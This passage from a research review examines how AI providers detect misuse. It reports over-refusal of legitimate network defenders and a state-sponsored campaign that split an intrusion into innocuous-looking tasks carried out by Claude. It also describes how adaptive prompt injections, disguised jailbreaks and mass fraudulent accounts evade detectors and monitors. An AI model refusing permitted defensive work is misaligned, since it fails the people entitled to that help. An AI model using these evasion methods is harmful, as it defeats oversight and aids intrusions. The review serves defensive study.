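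Vetting changes who can make a request, but it doesn't reveal what someone intends by a particular one. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who want reduced safeguards is hostile, and that vetting approves 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the hostile ones. Hostile users then make up about one in 18,000 of those approved. That is a large improvement, though vetting also rejects one honest applicant in ten. The gain would disappear if an approved attacker could do 18 times as much damage as an unapproved one, which is plausible when approval unlocks exploit development.

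### Who gets left out, and who gets in

For Defense Access, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. A small penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access and lacks an industry credential must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs two testers with recognised certificates and proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. These checks are reasonable for people who want help breaking into computers, but a talented newcomer or a firm in its first year will struggle to pass them.

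Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so an independent researcher generally can't get reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest general models. Anthropic lets individuals use even Mythos 5.2 under Defense Access, but not for penetration testing.

A wider drawback, described in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), is that two AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That should help hospitals and water companies with small budgets, but OpenAI still decides whom to approve.

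Attackers can also lie about who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on more than 16 million exchanges. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of networks that replaced each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Requiring a photo ID instead of an email address would make it harder to create that many fake accounts, but a spy or a fraudster may need only one approved account, and could steal it from an honest user.

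### Patterns across many requests

Each request in the copying campaigns could look harmless. AI News gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. The purpose became clear only when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had the same feature, with more serious consequences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided the operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

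Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified the affected organisations. The case supports the argument for records, because the pattern of activity revealed the attackers when single requests had not. But some of the break-ins had succeeded before the pattern was clear enough to act on, which shows the risk of relying on records. Checking the operators' claimed employers might have stopped them earlier, or might only have led them to look for a more convincing cover story.

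*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark (2026)* states more generally that a monitor's designers can't list every harmful aim in advance, and that the harm may lie in one message or be spread over many. Repeated requests can still reveal an attacker, but only if the operator can link them.

An attacker who uses several accounts removes that link. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that tries to restore it by grouping similar requests, whoever sent them. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. Another model turns the request into a list of numbers e that represents its meaning. The system compares e with the centre c of each existing group and picks the group j with the largest value of

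e · cⱼ

If even that value is too low, the request starts a new group. A language model reviews a group when one of its requests looks suspicious enough by itself, or when the group's highest scores total more than a set threshold. For instance, five requests that each score 0.4 might all pass separately, but their total of 2.0 could trigger a review. Most requests never reach this step, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

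Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on attacks that spread a hacking exercise over many accounts. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks, but nearly all of those confined to one conversation. The researchers then mixed the attacks into harmless traffic and compared the two monitors at similar false-positive rates.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Standard monitor | Monitor that groups requests |
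|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% of attacks caught, 2.72% false positives | 81.1% to 87.2% caught, 2.35% to 3.09% false positives |
| 100 | 55% caught, 1.47% false positives | 65.8% caught, 1.47% false positives |

The improvement is moderate. Both monitors do worse when attacks are rarer, and in real traffic attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. The false-positive rates are also far above the 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers flagged, although the two systems look for different things. Brown and colleagues write that the monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a careful attacker can still hide the connections between requests. In two months of testing by six red-teamers, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, since people developing a jailbreak tend to reuse versions of it across accounts.

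Grouping requests still doesn't show why people sent them. In this experiment, the monitor's rules forbade hacking exercises, which many honest students do. A class working on the same assignment would send many related requests from separate accounts, much as an attacker would.

### When the history misleads

Even the history of one conversation can mislead a model. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, gave eight models real questions from a security forum, either directly or after an exchange the researchers had written. For 50 ambiguous questions, the models complied fully 75.3% of the time when asked directly. This fell to 57.8% after an exchange in which the assistant had refused the same question, and rose to 81.0% after one in which it had agreed.

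The question was identical each time and the earlier replies were fabricated, so the changes can't reflect better knowledge of the user. In a smaller test, models complied 67 times out of 160 after a refusal and 108 times after the assistant had agreed to something unrelated. A past refusal may be a reasonable warning sign, but past agreement on another subject is very weak evidence that a request is safe.

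Yang and colleagues also tested conversations that built up to a request in stages. Full compliance across 75 questions fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. Most of the models became more cautious, but two of the eight became more compliant. Full compliance fell even on clearly benign questions, from 199 out of 200 to 180, though the added caution might be welcome on the 25 high-risk ones.

A history is most useful when the operator recorded it and knows it is genuine. The operator can also use a record of where text came from to distinguish the user's request from instructions injected through a web page.

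### Retention and privacy

A system can judge records only if someone keeps them. By default, Anthropic requires customers using Claude Mythos 5.2 to let it retain their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This creates a risk for security teams, whose prompts may describe flaws they haven't fixed yet, because a leak would reveal those flaws to attackers. Ordinary users lose some privacy when a monitor compares accounts, since software, and occasionally an investigator, reads their questions alongside those of strangers. People with an embarrassing illness or a violent partner may decide not to ask.

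Some customers have agreements under which the AI company stores nothing. OpenAI handles such agreements separately from Daybreak approval. Anthropic lets eligible customers keep theirs for now, and is preparing a system that would monitor prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure. The system would reduce how much sensitive material Anthropic holds, but it would presumably also make it harder to spot an attacker who spreads one operation over several customers' accounts, unless the separate monitors share some findings.

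## Do detectors learn intent or surface features?

A text classifier can score well on a benchmark without learning anything about intent. This matters because benchmark scores, which are often close to perfect, are the main evidence that classifiers can tell hostile messages from honest ones. Suppose all the attacks in a benchmark come from an online forum and all the harmless messages come from an archive of office emails. A classifier that flags everything except office emails would get every message right, but it would also flag every harmless message from any other source.

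A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Researchers test whether a detector relies on shortcuts by running it on data from a new source, or on texts whose wording suggests a different label than their meaning does.

### Testing on an unseen dataset

Engineers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They pool their data, divide it at random into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. Every part contains messages from every source, so the classifier has always trained on messages much like the ones in the test. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, engineers instead train on all the datasets but one, test on that one, and repeat for each dataset.

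Fomin compared the two methods on the 18 pooled datasets described earlier, in which 47% of the messages are malicious. The detectors were linear probes on the activations of open-weight language models. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when tested on an unseen dataset. For probes on three other models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower on unseen datasets than under cross-validation.

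An AUC of 0.912 is far better than guessing, so much of what the probe learned carries over to new data. But detection rates vary widely between datasets and between models, and a cross-validation score would not reveal this. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench when it had not been trained on them. On a dataset of attacks called InjecAgent, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9%, while a probe on the small model Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

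Some of the fall in AUC may come from differences in scale between probes, because Fomin pooled scores from probes trained on different data, and a score of 0.4 may not mean the same thing for each. Pooling can't explain all of the fall, since the AUC within single unseen datasets also went as low as 0.655.

Other detectors show similar gaps. The text classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* was 100% accurate on a random split but 75.5% accurate when most of the test attacks were of types absent from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test messages shared their first 50 characters with a training message, so memorization alone could explain much of the perfect score.

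In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a classifier on data from a two-phase contest in which people attacked an email assistant. The classifier predicted which emails would get past the assistant's defences. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and is at best 1, was 0.821 on a random split of the data, but 0.457 when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second.

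### How the source gives away the label

Fomin also trained classifiers to name the dataset that each message came from. The one that used a model's raw activations was right 89.1% of the time. The one that used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into parts that people can interpret more easily, was right 96.6% of the time. Guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time.

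The eleven datasets that are all malicious or all harmless are easy to exploit, because a classifier can recognise one by the length of its messages, their layout or a repeated opening line, without detecting what anyone is asking for. One of the harmless datasets contains 10,000 business emails from the company Enron. The probe flagged under 1% of new Enron emails when it had trained on others from that dataset, but 17.4% when it had not, probably because many of the emails left in the training data came from collections of attacks.

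Single-label datasets aren't the only cause of the drop in accuracy. On five datasets that mix attacks with harmless messages, accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points when the dataset was unseen. A mixed dataset can have its own regularities, for instance if its compilers wrote all the attacks from a few templates.

To find the features that act as shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight wⱼ in the full classifier with its weight when dataset i was missing from training, and took the lowest ratio:

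rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ )

A feature's r is near 1 if it keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, and near 0 if its weight comes from a single dataset. When features with r below 0.5 are counted as shortcuts, they make up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama 3.1 8B. The share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Removing these features hardly changed the results, probably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies didn't close the gap either, and changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One remedy, which deleted the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset, raised detection by 21.4 points on a set of malicious emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, whose attacks appear in the output of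 software tools. Information about the dataset seems to overlap with information about the attack. Some overlap is unavoidable, since a collection of email attacks differs from other collections partly in the kind of attack it contains.

Fomin ran two off-the-shelf text classifiers on the same data, one each from the companies ProtectAI and Deepset. Both are fine-tuned versions of the same small language model.

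| Share flagged | ProtectAI | Deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0% | 99.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Injected instructions in outside material | 8.0% | over 99.9% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless messages | 4.2% | 82.4% |

ProtectAI built its detector to find injections, so ignoring plain harmful requests is not a serious fault. But it also misses 92% of the injected instructions in outside material, which is a much more serious failure. Deepset's detector misses very little because it flags nearly every input.

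### Harmless text that resembles an attack

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences, to test whether detectors react to individual words. They looked for words that are common in injection attacks and rare in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore", and had a language model and three people with security expertise prune the list. A language model then wrote the sentences, each containing one, two or three of the words, and people checked them. In a typical example, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning. Li and Liu measured detection of real attacks separately.

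| Detector | Harmless NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of the harmless messages in Fomin's data. It flagged ten times that share of harmless sentences containing attack words, almost as high a rate as for real attacks.

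InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. After a first round of training, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. A language model wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences added to its training data. The share of NotInject it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks it caught rose slightly.

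Hashmi and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding part of NotInject to the training data. Their detector's false-positive rate on the rest of NotInject fell from 65.2% to 0.6%, while its F1 on a separate set of injection attacks fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. But NotInject contains only harmless text in one style, so the detector may have learned to recognise NotInject. This objection applies less strongly to Li and Liu's result, where the same language model wrote the extra training sentences and test sentences in much the same way.

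Newer models flag fewer of these sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one attack word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged at most 3.5% in any group, and two other models flagged none. But a low flag rate can also mean that a detector misses attacks. LlamaGuard 3 flagged almost nothing in Li and Liu's test and missed most of the attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) mixes NotInject with attacks from an unfamiliar dataset, so that a detector can't do well by flagging nothing.

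*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors respond to the form of a whole sentence. Its probes were over 98% accurate on harmful and harmless prompts from familiar datasets. A simple word-counting model was also that accurate in many cases, which suggests that the task was too easy to prove much. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two unfamiliar datasets.

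The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but keep the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these innocent prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the innocent prompts from two of the datasets, the probes flagged at most 17.3% of them. The probes had evidently learned how harmful prompts in the datasets tend to be phrased.

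When Wang and colleagues asked the language models underneath the probes whether a prompt was safe, the models were at least 96.5% accurate, including on the unfamiliar harmful prompts that the probes mostly missed. The text therefore contained the information, but the probes failed to use it. However, Wang and colleagues didn't report how the models judged the bread questions, which would have been a harder test. They also trained their probes on at most 500 prompts per dataset, far fewer than a company would use. But Kramár and colleagues, who built probes for Google's Gemini, also concluded that unfamiliar kinds of data remain a difficult problem, both for probes and for language models acting as classifiers.

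### Refusals to people defending a network

A language model deciding whether to refuse a request makes much the same judgement as a detector. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from defenders, so nearly every refusal was presumably a mistake. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with rates ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

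The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it), but none of the requests for help with reading logs. When defenders said they were authorised, the models refused 21.8% of their prompts, compared with 11.6% of the rest. They refused 50% of prompts that contained both a claim of authorisation and a word like "exploit".

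A model has some reason to discount such claims, but it is less clear why a claim should make refusal more likely. When Campbell and colleagues reworded prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall may be chance, because they reworded prompts that a model had already refused, and resubmitting a refused prompt unchanged sometimes works.

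Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A predictor based only on whether a prompt contained attack words or a claim of authorisation had an AUC of 0.572, barely better than guessing. One based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and wording together, had an AUC of 0.827. They conclude that the models react more to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful content than to particular words.

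The figure for keywords is low partly because keywords are rare. The refusal rates imply that only about 5% of prompts contained an attack word and that these prompts account for about 13% of refusals, so most refusals must have had some other cause. Hostile intent can't have been the cause either, because everyone in the data was defending a network. The embeddings predicted refusals well even though these people all had the same aim.

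### The same task with a different stated purpose

If a model responds to intent, its answers should change when the intent changes and the task stays the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, all with the same level of detail, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Language models wrote and filtered the prompts, and four people checked them.

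Uppaal and colleagues ran 20 models and graded each answer as safe (S = 1) or unsafe (S = 0). Their main measure counts a set only if all three answers are safe:

triplet safety = average over all sets of S(benign) × S(dual-use) × S(malicious)

Every model scored lower on being safe on all three versions than on average safety. That score is a product of ones and zeros, which can't exceed their average, so the differences between models are more informative than the drop. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on all three versions more often. A model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everyone, so Uppaal and colleagues also measured helpfulness, scoring unsafe answers as zero. The average was 0.42 out of 1, and the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56.

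The dual-use paraphrases in each set ask for the same thing and are equally ambiguous. On average, models answered every version safely in 53% of sets and every version unsafely in 21%. In the other 25%, some answers were safe and some weren't. Some of this inconsistency is probably chance, since most models ran at default settings, under which a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The rest comes from differences in wording that had no bearing on intent.

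Models gave some unsafe answers even though they could identify the risk in the prompt. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate. Sometimes the model recommended an unrestricted answer, so it had missed the risk. In other cases it recommended a limited answer or a refusal, even though it hadn't given one. GPT-5.4's failures were more often of the second kind, so it might do better as a separate judge of prompts than its answers suggest.

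The study is also relevant to OpenAI's policy of giving general answers to ambiguous requests. High-level answers that stayed on the original topic were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 19% for answers that turned the request into a safer task. These figures depend on an automatic grader. On dual-use prompts, its harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single person's scores differed by 0.56.

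The malicious prompts in OpenSafeIntent reveal their purpose in the text, so the dataset is a good test of whether models use expressed intent. It doesn't test whether they can detect concealed intent, and the nephew would conceal his by sending the benign version.

### When surface features are good evidence

Defenders of text classifiers can reply that every reader, human or machine, sees only the surface of a text. If attackers use a word more often than honest people do, the word is evidence of an attack, whether or not the classifier understands why. Graham's spam filter relied entirely on this kind of evidence.

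A detector can rely on a word as a sign of attack if the word is about as telling in real traffic as it was in training. Suppose "ignore" appears in 30% of a benchmark's attacks and 0.1% of its harmless messages. The word then multiplies the odds of an attack by 300. If the detector is used on messages from programmers, who use the word in 3% of their honest messages, it should multiply the odds by only 10. The detector will still apply the factor of 300, which it learned from the particular datasets pooled for the benchmark, and so will overstate the evidence that a programmer's message is an attack.

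The natural remedy is to train on a wider range of data, including honest uses of suspicious words. Li and Liu's retraining supports this, with the reservation about style. *GuardNet* (2026), which describes a detector of injections and jailbreaks, also credits diverse data for the detector's progress. After an early version had an F1 of 0.46 on an unseen dataset, the developers added attacks in more languages and styles. But the evidence is thin because they compared versions on only 50 prompts, all written by a language model.

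*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) ran a more systematic test. It added extra datasets to the training of several guard models and measured detection on datasets they hadn't seen. Detection of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, improved consistently, but detection of some other problems didn't improve or got worse. Fomin's probes also lost accuracy on unseen datasets after training on 16 others. Training on more varied data seems to fix the mistakes developers anticipated, but to help only sometimes with others.

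### What a test of intent would hold constant

The best template for such a test comes from a related problem. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) examines whether detectors that check behaviour against a written rule actually use the rule. It pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the answer. For example, one rule might require deleting data within 90 days and the other keeping it for at least 90 days. A company that kept data for 400 days breaks only the deletion rule, and one that kept it for 30 days breaks only the retention rule.

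Across 800 such cases, a word-counting model had an AUC of exactly 0.5, and off-the-shelf guard models scored between 0.50 and 0.54. A language model limited to a one-token answer scored 0.507. When Sadhu and colleagues let it reason step by step on a sample of the cases, it scored 0.849. Many of the guard models had done well on ordinary compliance benchmarks, where scenarios that sound like violations usually are violations.

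A test of intent detection could use the same principle. Hostile and honest messages would need to match in:

- the dataset they come from, and their format and length
- the topic, the task and the amount of technical detail
- the share that contain attack words
- the share that claim a good reason or authorisation

The intent labels would have to come from outside the text, such as from a record of what each sender did next. Researchers couldn't match the messages completely, because identical texts would leave nothing to detect. They would have to keep the differences that arise when real senders pursue different aims through the same task.

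A cyber defence competition could supply much of this. The organisers would randomly assign people to attack or defend similar systems, record everything they asked an AI model, and compare requests for the same task. A detector that scored about 0.5 on those pairs would be responding to the task alone. One that scored well, including on a competition it hadn't trained on, would be detecting some sign of the sender's intent in the text. However, the attackers would be playing a role and would have less reason than real criminals to hide what they were doing.

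## What happens when attackers adapt, and what evasion costs them

Static tests can't show how well a detector would perform against attackers who revise a message after the detector catches it. But a message that hides its purpose well enough to get past the detector may no longer achieve that purpose.

### Static and adaptive tests of the same detectors

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested four detectors of injected instructions in both ways. Their static test used one standard attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading material that may contain injections. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker had up to 800 tries per scenario and saw the detector's verdict and score after each one. An attack succeeded only if it got past the detector and the agent then carried out the attacker's task. These are the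 results for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Detector | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Three of the four detectors failed in at least 90% of scenarios, and PIGuard failed in 71%. Successful attacks did take more tries with the detectors than with no detector. But the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, so some of PIGuard's resistance may come from flagging harmless text.

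The static results would have misled anyone choosing a detector. When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no detector, so any detector tested with it would have appeared to stop every attack. The adaptive attacker succeeded against the same model without a detector in 75% of scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues also observe that many successful injections were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intention of overriding the user's instructions. They argue that a detector that sees such text out of context can't flag it without raising many more false alarms. Their observation comes from examples rather than a measurement, but it fits the argument that text does not determine intent. If they are right, adaptive attackers succeed partly by making their messages more like those that honest people send.

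Another comparison found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard, and recorded the most successful attack on each. The average success rate of these attacks rose from 21.7% in static tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. The static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 chosen for being vulnerable, so the selection may explain some of the rise.

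The researchers used only 40 cases because adaptive attacks on the full set would have cost too much. Cost is probably one reason static tests remain common. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of injected instructions, still assumes an attacker who gets no feedback and never adapts.

### Whether a hidden instruction still works

People who think text is enough in practice expect evasion to weaken an attack, as it did for Graham's spammers, who could get past the filter only with a duller sales pitch. Many security researchers expect a patient attacker to find a version of the attack that evades the classifier and works almost as well.

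In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) used an automated tool to rewrite 91 injected instructions to get past each of two detectors, ProtectAI's and the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas then ran the originals and the rewrites on a small open-weight model to see which ones it followed.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI |
|---|---|---|
| Originals the detector missed | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Rewrites the detector missed | 98.9% | 86.8% |
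| Originals that worked on the model | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Rewrites that worked on the model | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Rewrites that got past the detector and worked | 15.4% | 16.5% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the last row are 8.8% to 23.1% for Prompt Guard 2 and 8.8% to 24.2% for ProtectAI. Rewriting the attacks to hide them cut their success rate by about half or more.

Rewriting may even have lowered the attacker's average success rate. In Biswas's full set of injections, 23% of the originals got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked on the same model, and 29% did so against ProtectAI. Both rates are higher than those for the rewrites, though the difference could be partly chance. These detectors already missed most attacks, so the attacker had little to gain from hiding them, and rewriting risked making them less effective on the model.

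The 13 injections that told the model to use emoji in place of text were an exception to these averages. All 13 originals worked, and nine of their rewrites (69%, with an interval of 46% to 92%) got past ProtectAI and still worked. Biswas calls this the most dangerous category because it succeeds most often, but an answer full of emoji does little harm.

Scams are more worrying, because rewriting them probably helped the attacker. Prompt Guard 2 had caught 78% of the injected scams and misinformation in their original form, but 5 of 13 rewritten scams got past it and worked. Biswas regards all the rewriting results as a lower bound, since a better tool or more tries would probably raise them.

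The rewriting itself seems to weaken the attacks, because the original attacks that detectors missed were not noticeably weak. On a somewhat larger model, 38% of the originals that ProtectAI missed worked, compared with 46% of those it caught. For Prompt Guard 2, 44% of the missed originals worked, compared with 37% of those caught. The intervals overlap for both detectors, so there is no sign that either is better at catching the attacks most likely to work.

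Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further in *PIShield*, suggesting that stealth and effect "may be inherently contradictory" for attacks on their detector. The detector is a linear probe that checks a model's activations for signs that outside text contains an instruction. Their suggestion is plausible, because a model presumably has to recognise an instruction to follow it, and the probe looks for traces of that recognition. In static tests, PIShield missed 1.4% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless texts.

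PIShield's adaptive test was fairly weak. It gave the attacker full access to the probe and the model, but used only one automated method, run for 100 steps on 100 samples from each of four datasets. PIShield missed 2% of the attacks on one dataset and none on the others. Nasr and colleagues consider this family of methods unreliable on text, and say a run usually takes 500 steps. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the best image detector also failed, but a redesigned one succeeded.

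Zou and colleagues also report only how often the probe missed the altered injections, not whether those injections still worked. An attack that was bad at both evading the probe and keeping the injections effective would give the same result as one in which those goals conflict. To show a conflict, they would need to measure how much less effective an injection becomes as it gets harder to detect.

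### What a disguise costs a jailbreaker

A jailbreaker who disguises a request still needs the model to understand it and give a good answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Both disguises were of the kind that had got past Anthropic's first-generation classifiers. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when they were asked plainly, but only 32.3% under the first disguise and 49% under the second. Guessing would score 25%, so the first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

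A loss that large would protect the public even when the classifier failed. But Cunningham and colleagues caution that attackers can probably find disguises with a smaller loss, because the loss varies so much from one disguise to another.

Later work at Anthropic supports that caution. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five sets of harmless science questions. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at reading disguised text, so defenders can rely less on this loss of accuracy as models improve.

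Zhu and colleagues also tested which jailbreaks could get 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest classifier. Most rarely succeeded. Some elaborate disguises got between 52% and 92% of the prompts through, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy. One automated attack got 92% to 100% through and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Versions of this attack that the classifier rated less suspicious reduced accuracy no more than the others. Many jailbreaks therefore seem to face a tradeoff between evading the classifier and keeping the model accurate, but the tradeoff nearly disappears for the strongest one.

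They recommend that developers stop relying on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right, though the loss may still matter for harder work. It averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least, and it reached 40% in a preliminary test on a task with many steps. All the tests used Claude models and harmless questions, so the figures for real weapons work could differ.

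### A hundred tries

Even a costly disguise may be worth using if tries are cheap. Suppose a detector catches each try 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 tries gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With a detector that catches 99.9%, the chance is about 10% after 100 tries, but it reaches 63% after 1,000. The cost of evasion lowers these figures without changing the pattern. If only 40% of the messages that get through still work, the chance that at least one of 100 both gets through and works is

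1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.4)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

Nasr and colleagues held an attack contest with more than 500 participants. When PromptGuard protected the agent, between 1% and 24% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. But in each of the 29 scenarios, which used various defences, at least one participant succeeded, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the detector or the attacker. If the detector misses only one kind of attack, an attacker who only tries variations of another kind will fail all 100 times. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

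*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of such learning in automated 500-round campaigns to make chatbots disclose protected information. The strongest model-based defences held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A 200-round test would have missed these failures. A filter on the chatbot's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, probably because it is easier to spot a known secret in an answer than to recognise every way of asking for it.

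### Bans, rate limits and hidden scores

An operator can make repeated attempts more expensive by banning accounts. If it bans an account after five flags, an attacker who is caught 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through before the ban, and needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. The attacker's success then depends largely on the price of accounts, and one network that copied Claude's abilities ran more than 20,000 at once. Stronger identity checks would raise that price, but they would also reduce users' access and privacy somewhat, as *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out.

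Bans also affect honest people whose work resembles an attack. A penetration tester whose ordinary requests trigger one false alarm a day would lose their account within a week. Bans can't stop someone who plants an instruction on a web page, because that person doesn't need an account with the operator. But such an attacker may not learn whether the detector caught the instruction, which makes it harder to adapt.

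The automated attack that Zhu and colleagues found effective comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that it defeated the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, even though its only feedback was whether the system had flagged each query. The attack took 660,000 queries and $330 for Claude, and 800,000 queries and $210 for GPT-5.

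Those prices are very low, but the researchers spent months developing the attack and used accounts that were exempt from bans. A rate limit would also have slowed them. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need almost two years to send 660,000, and the company would probably have changed the classifier by then. An attacker with 1,000 accounts, however, could send them in a day.

Hiding the detector's score gives the attacker less to learn from each failure. The automated attacker tested by Nasr and colleagues had access to the score and typically succeeded within dozens of tries, whereas Davies and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands without it. The systems differ too much for the score to explain the whole gap. Hiding the score probably lengthens the search a good deal, but it doesn't prevent success. An operator who uses a public detector can't hide the score, since anyone can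 run a copy.

Davies and colleagues note that their attack triggered a large number of flags, and recommend that operators monitor queries in batches. Brown and colleagues report that their monitor, which groups similar requests across accounts, identified misuse up to 31% sooner than ordinary monitors. If earlier detection limited the attacker in the example above to 69 tries instead of 100, the chance of getting through would fall from 63% to 50%.

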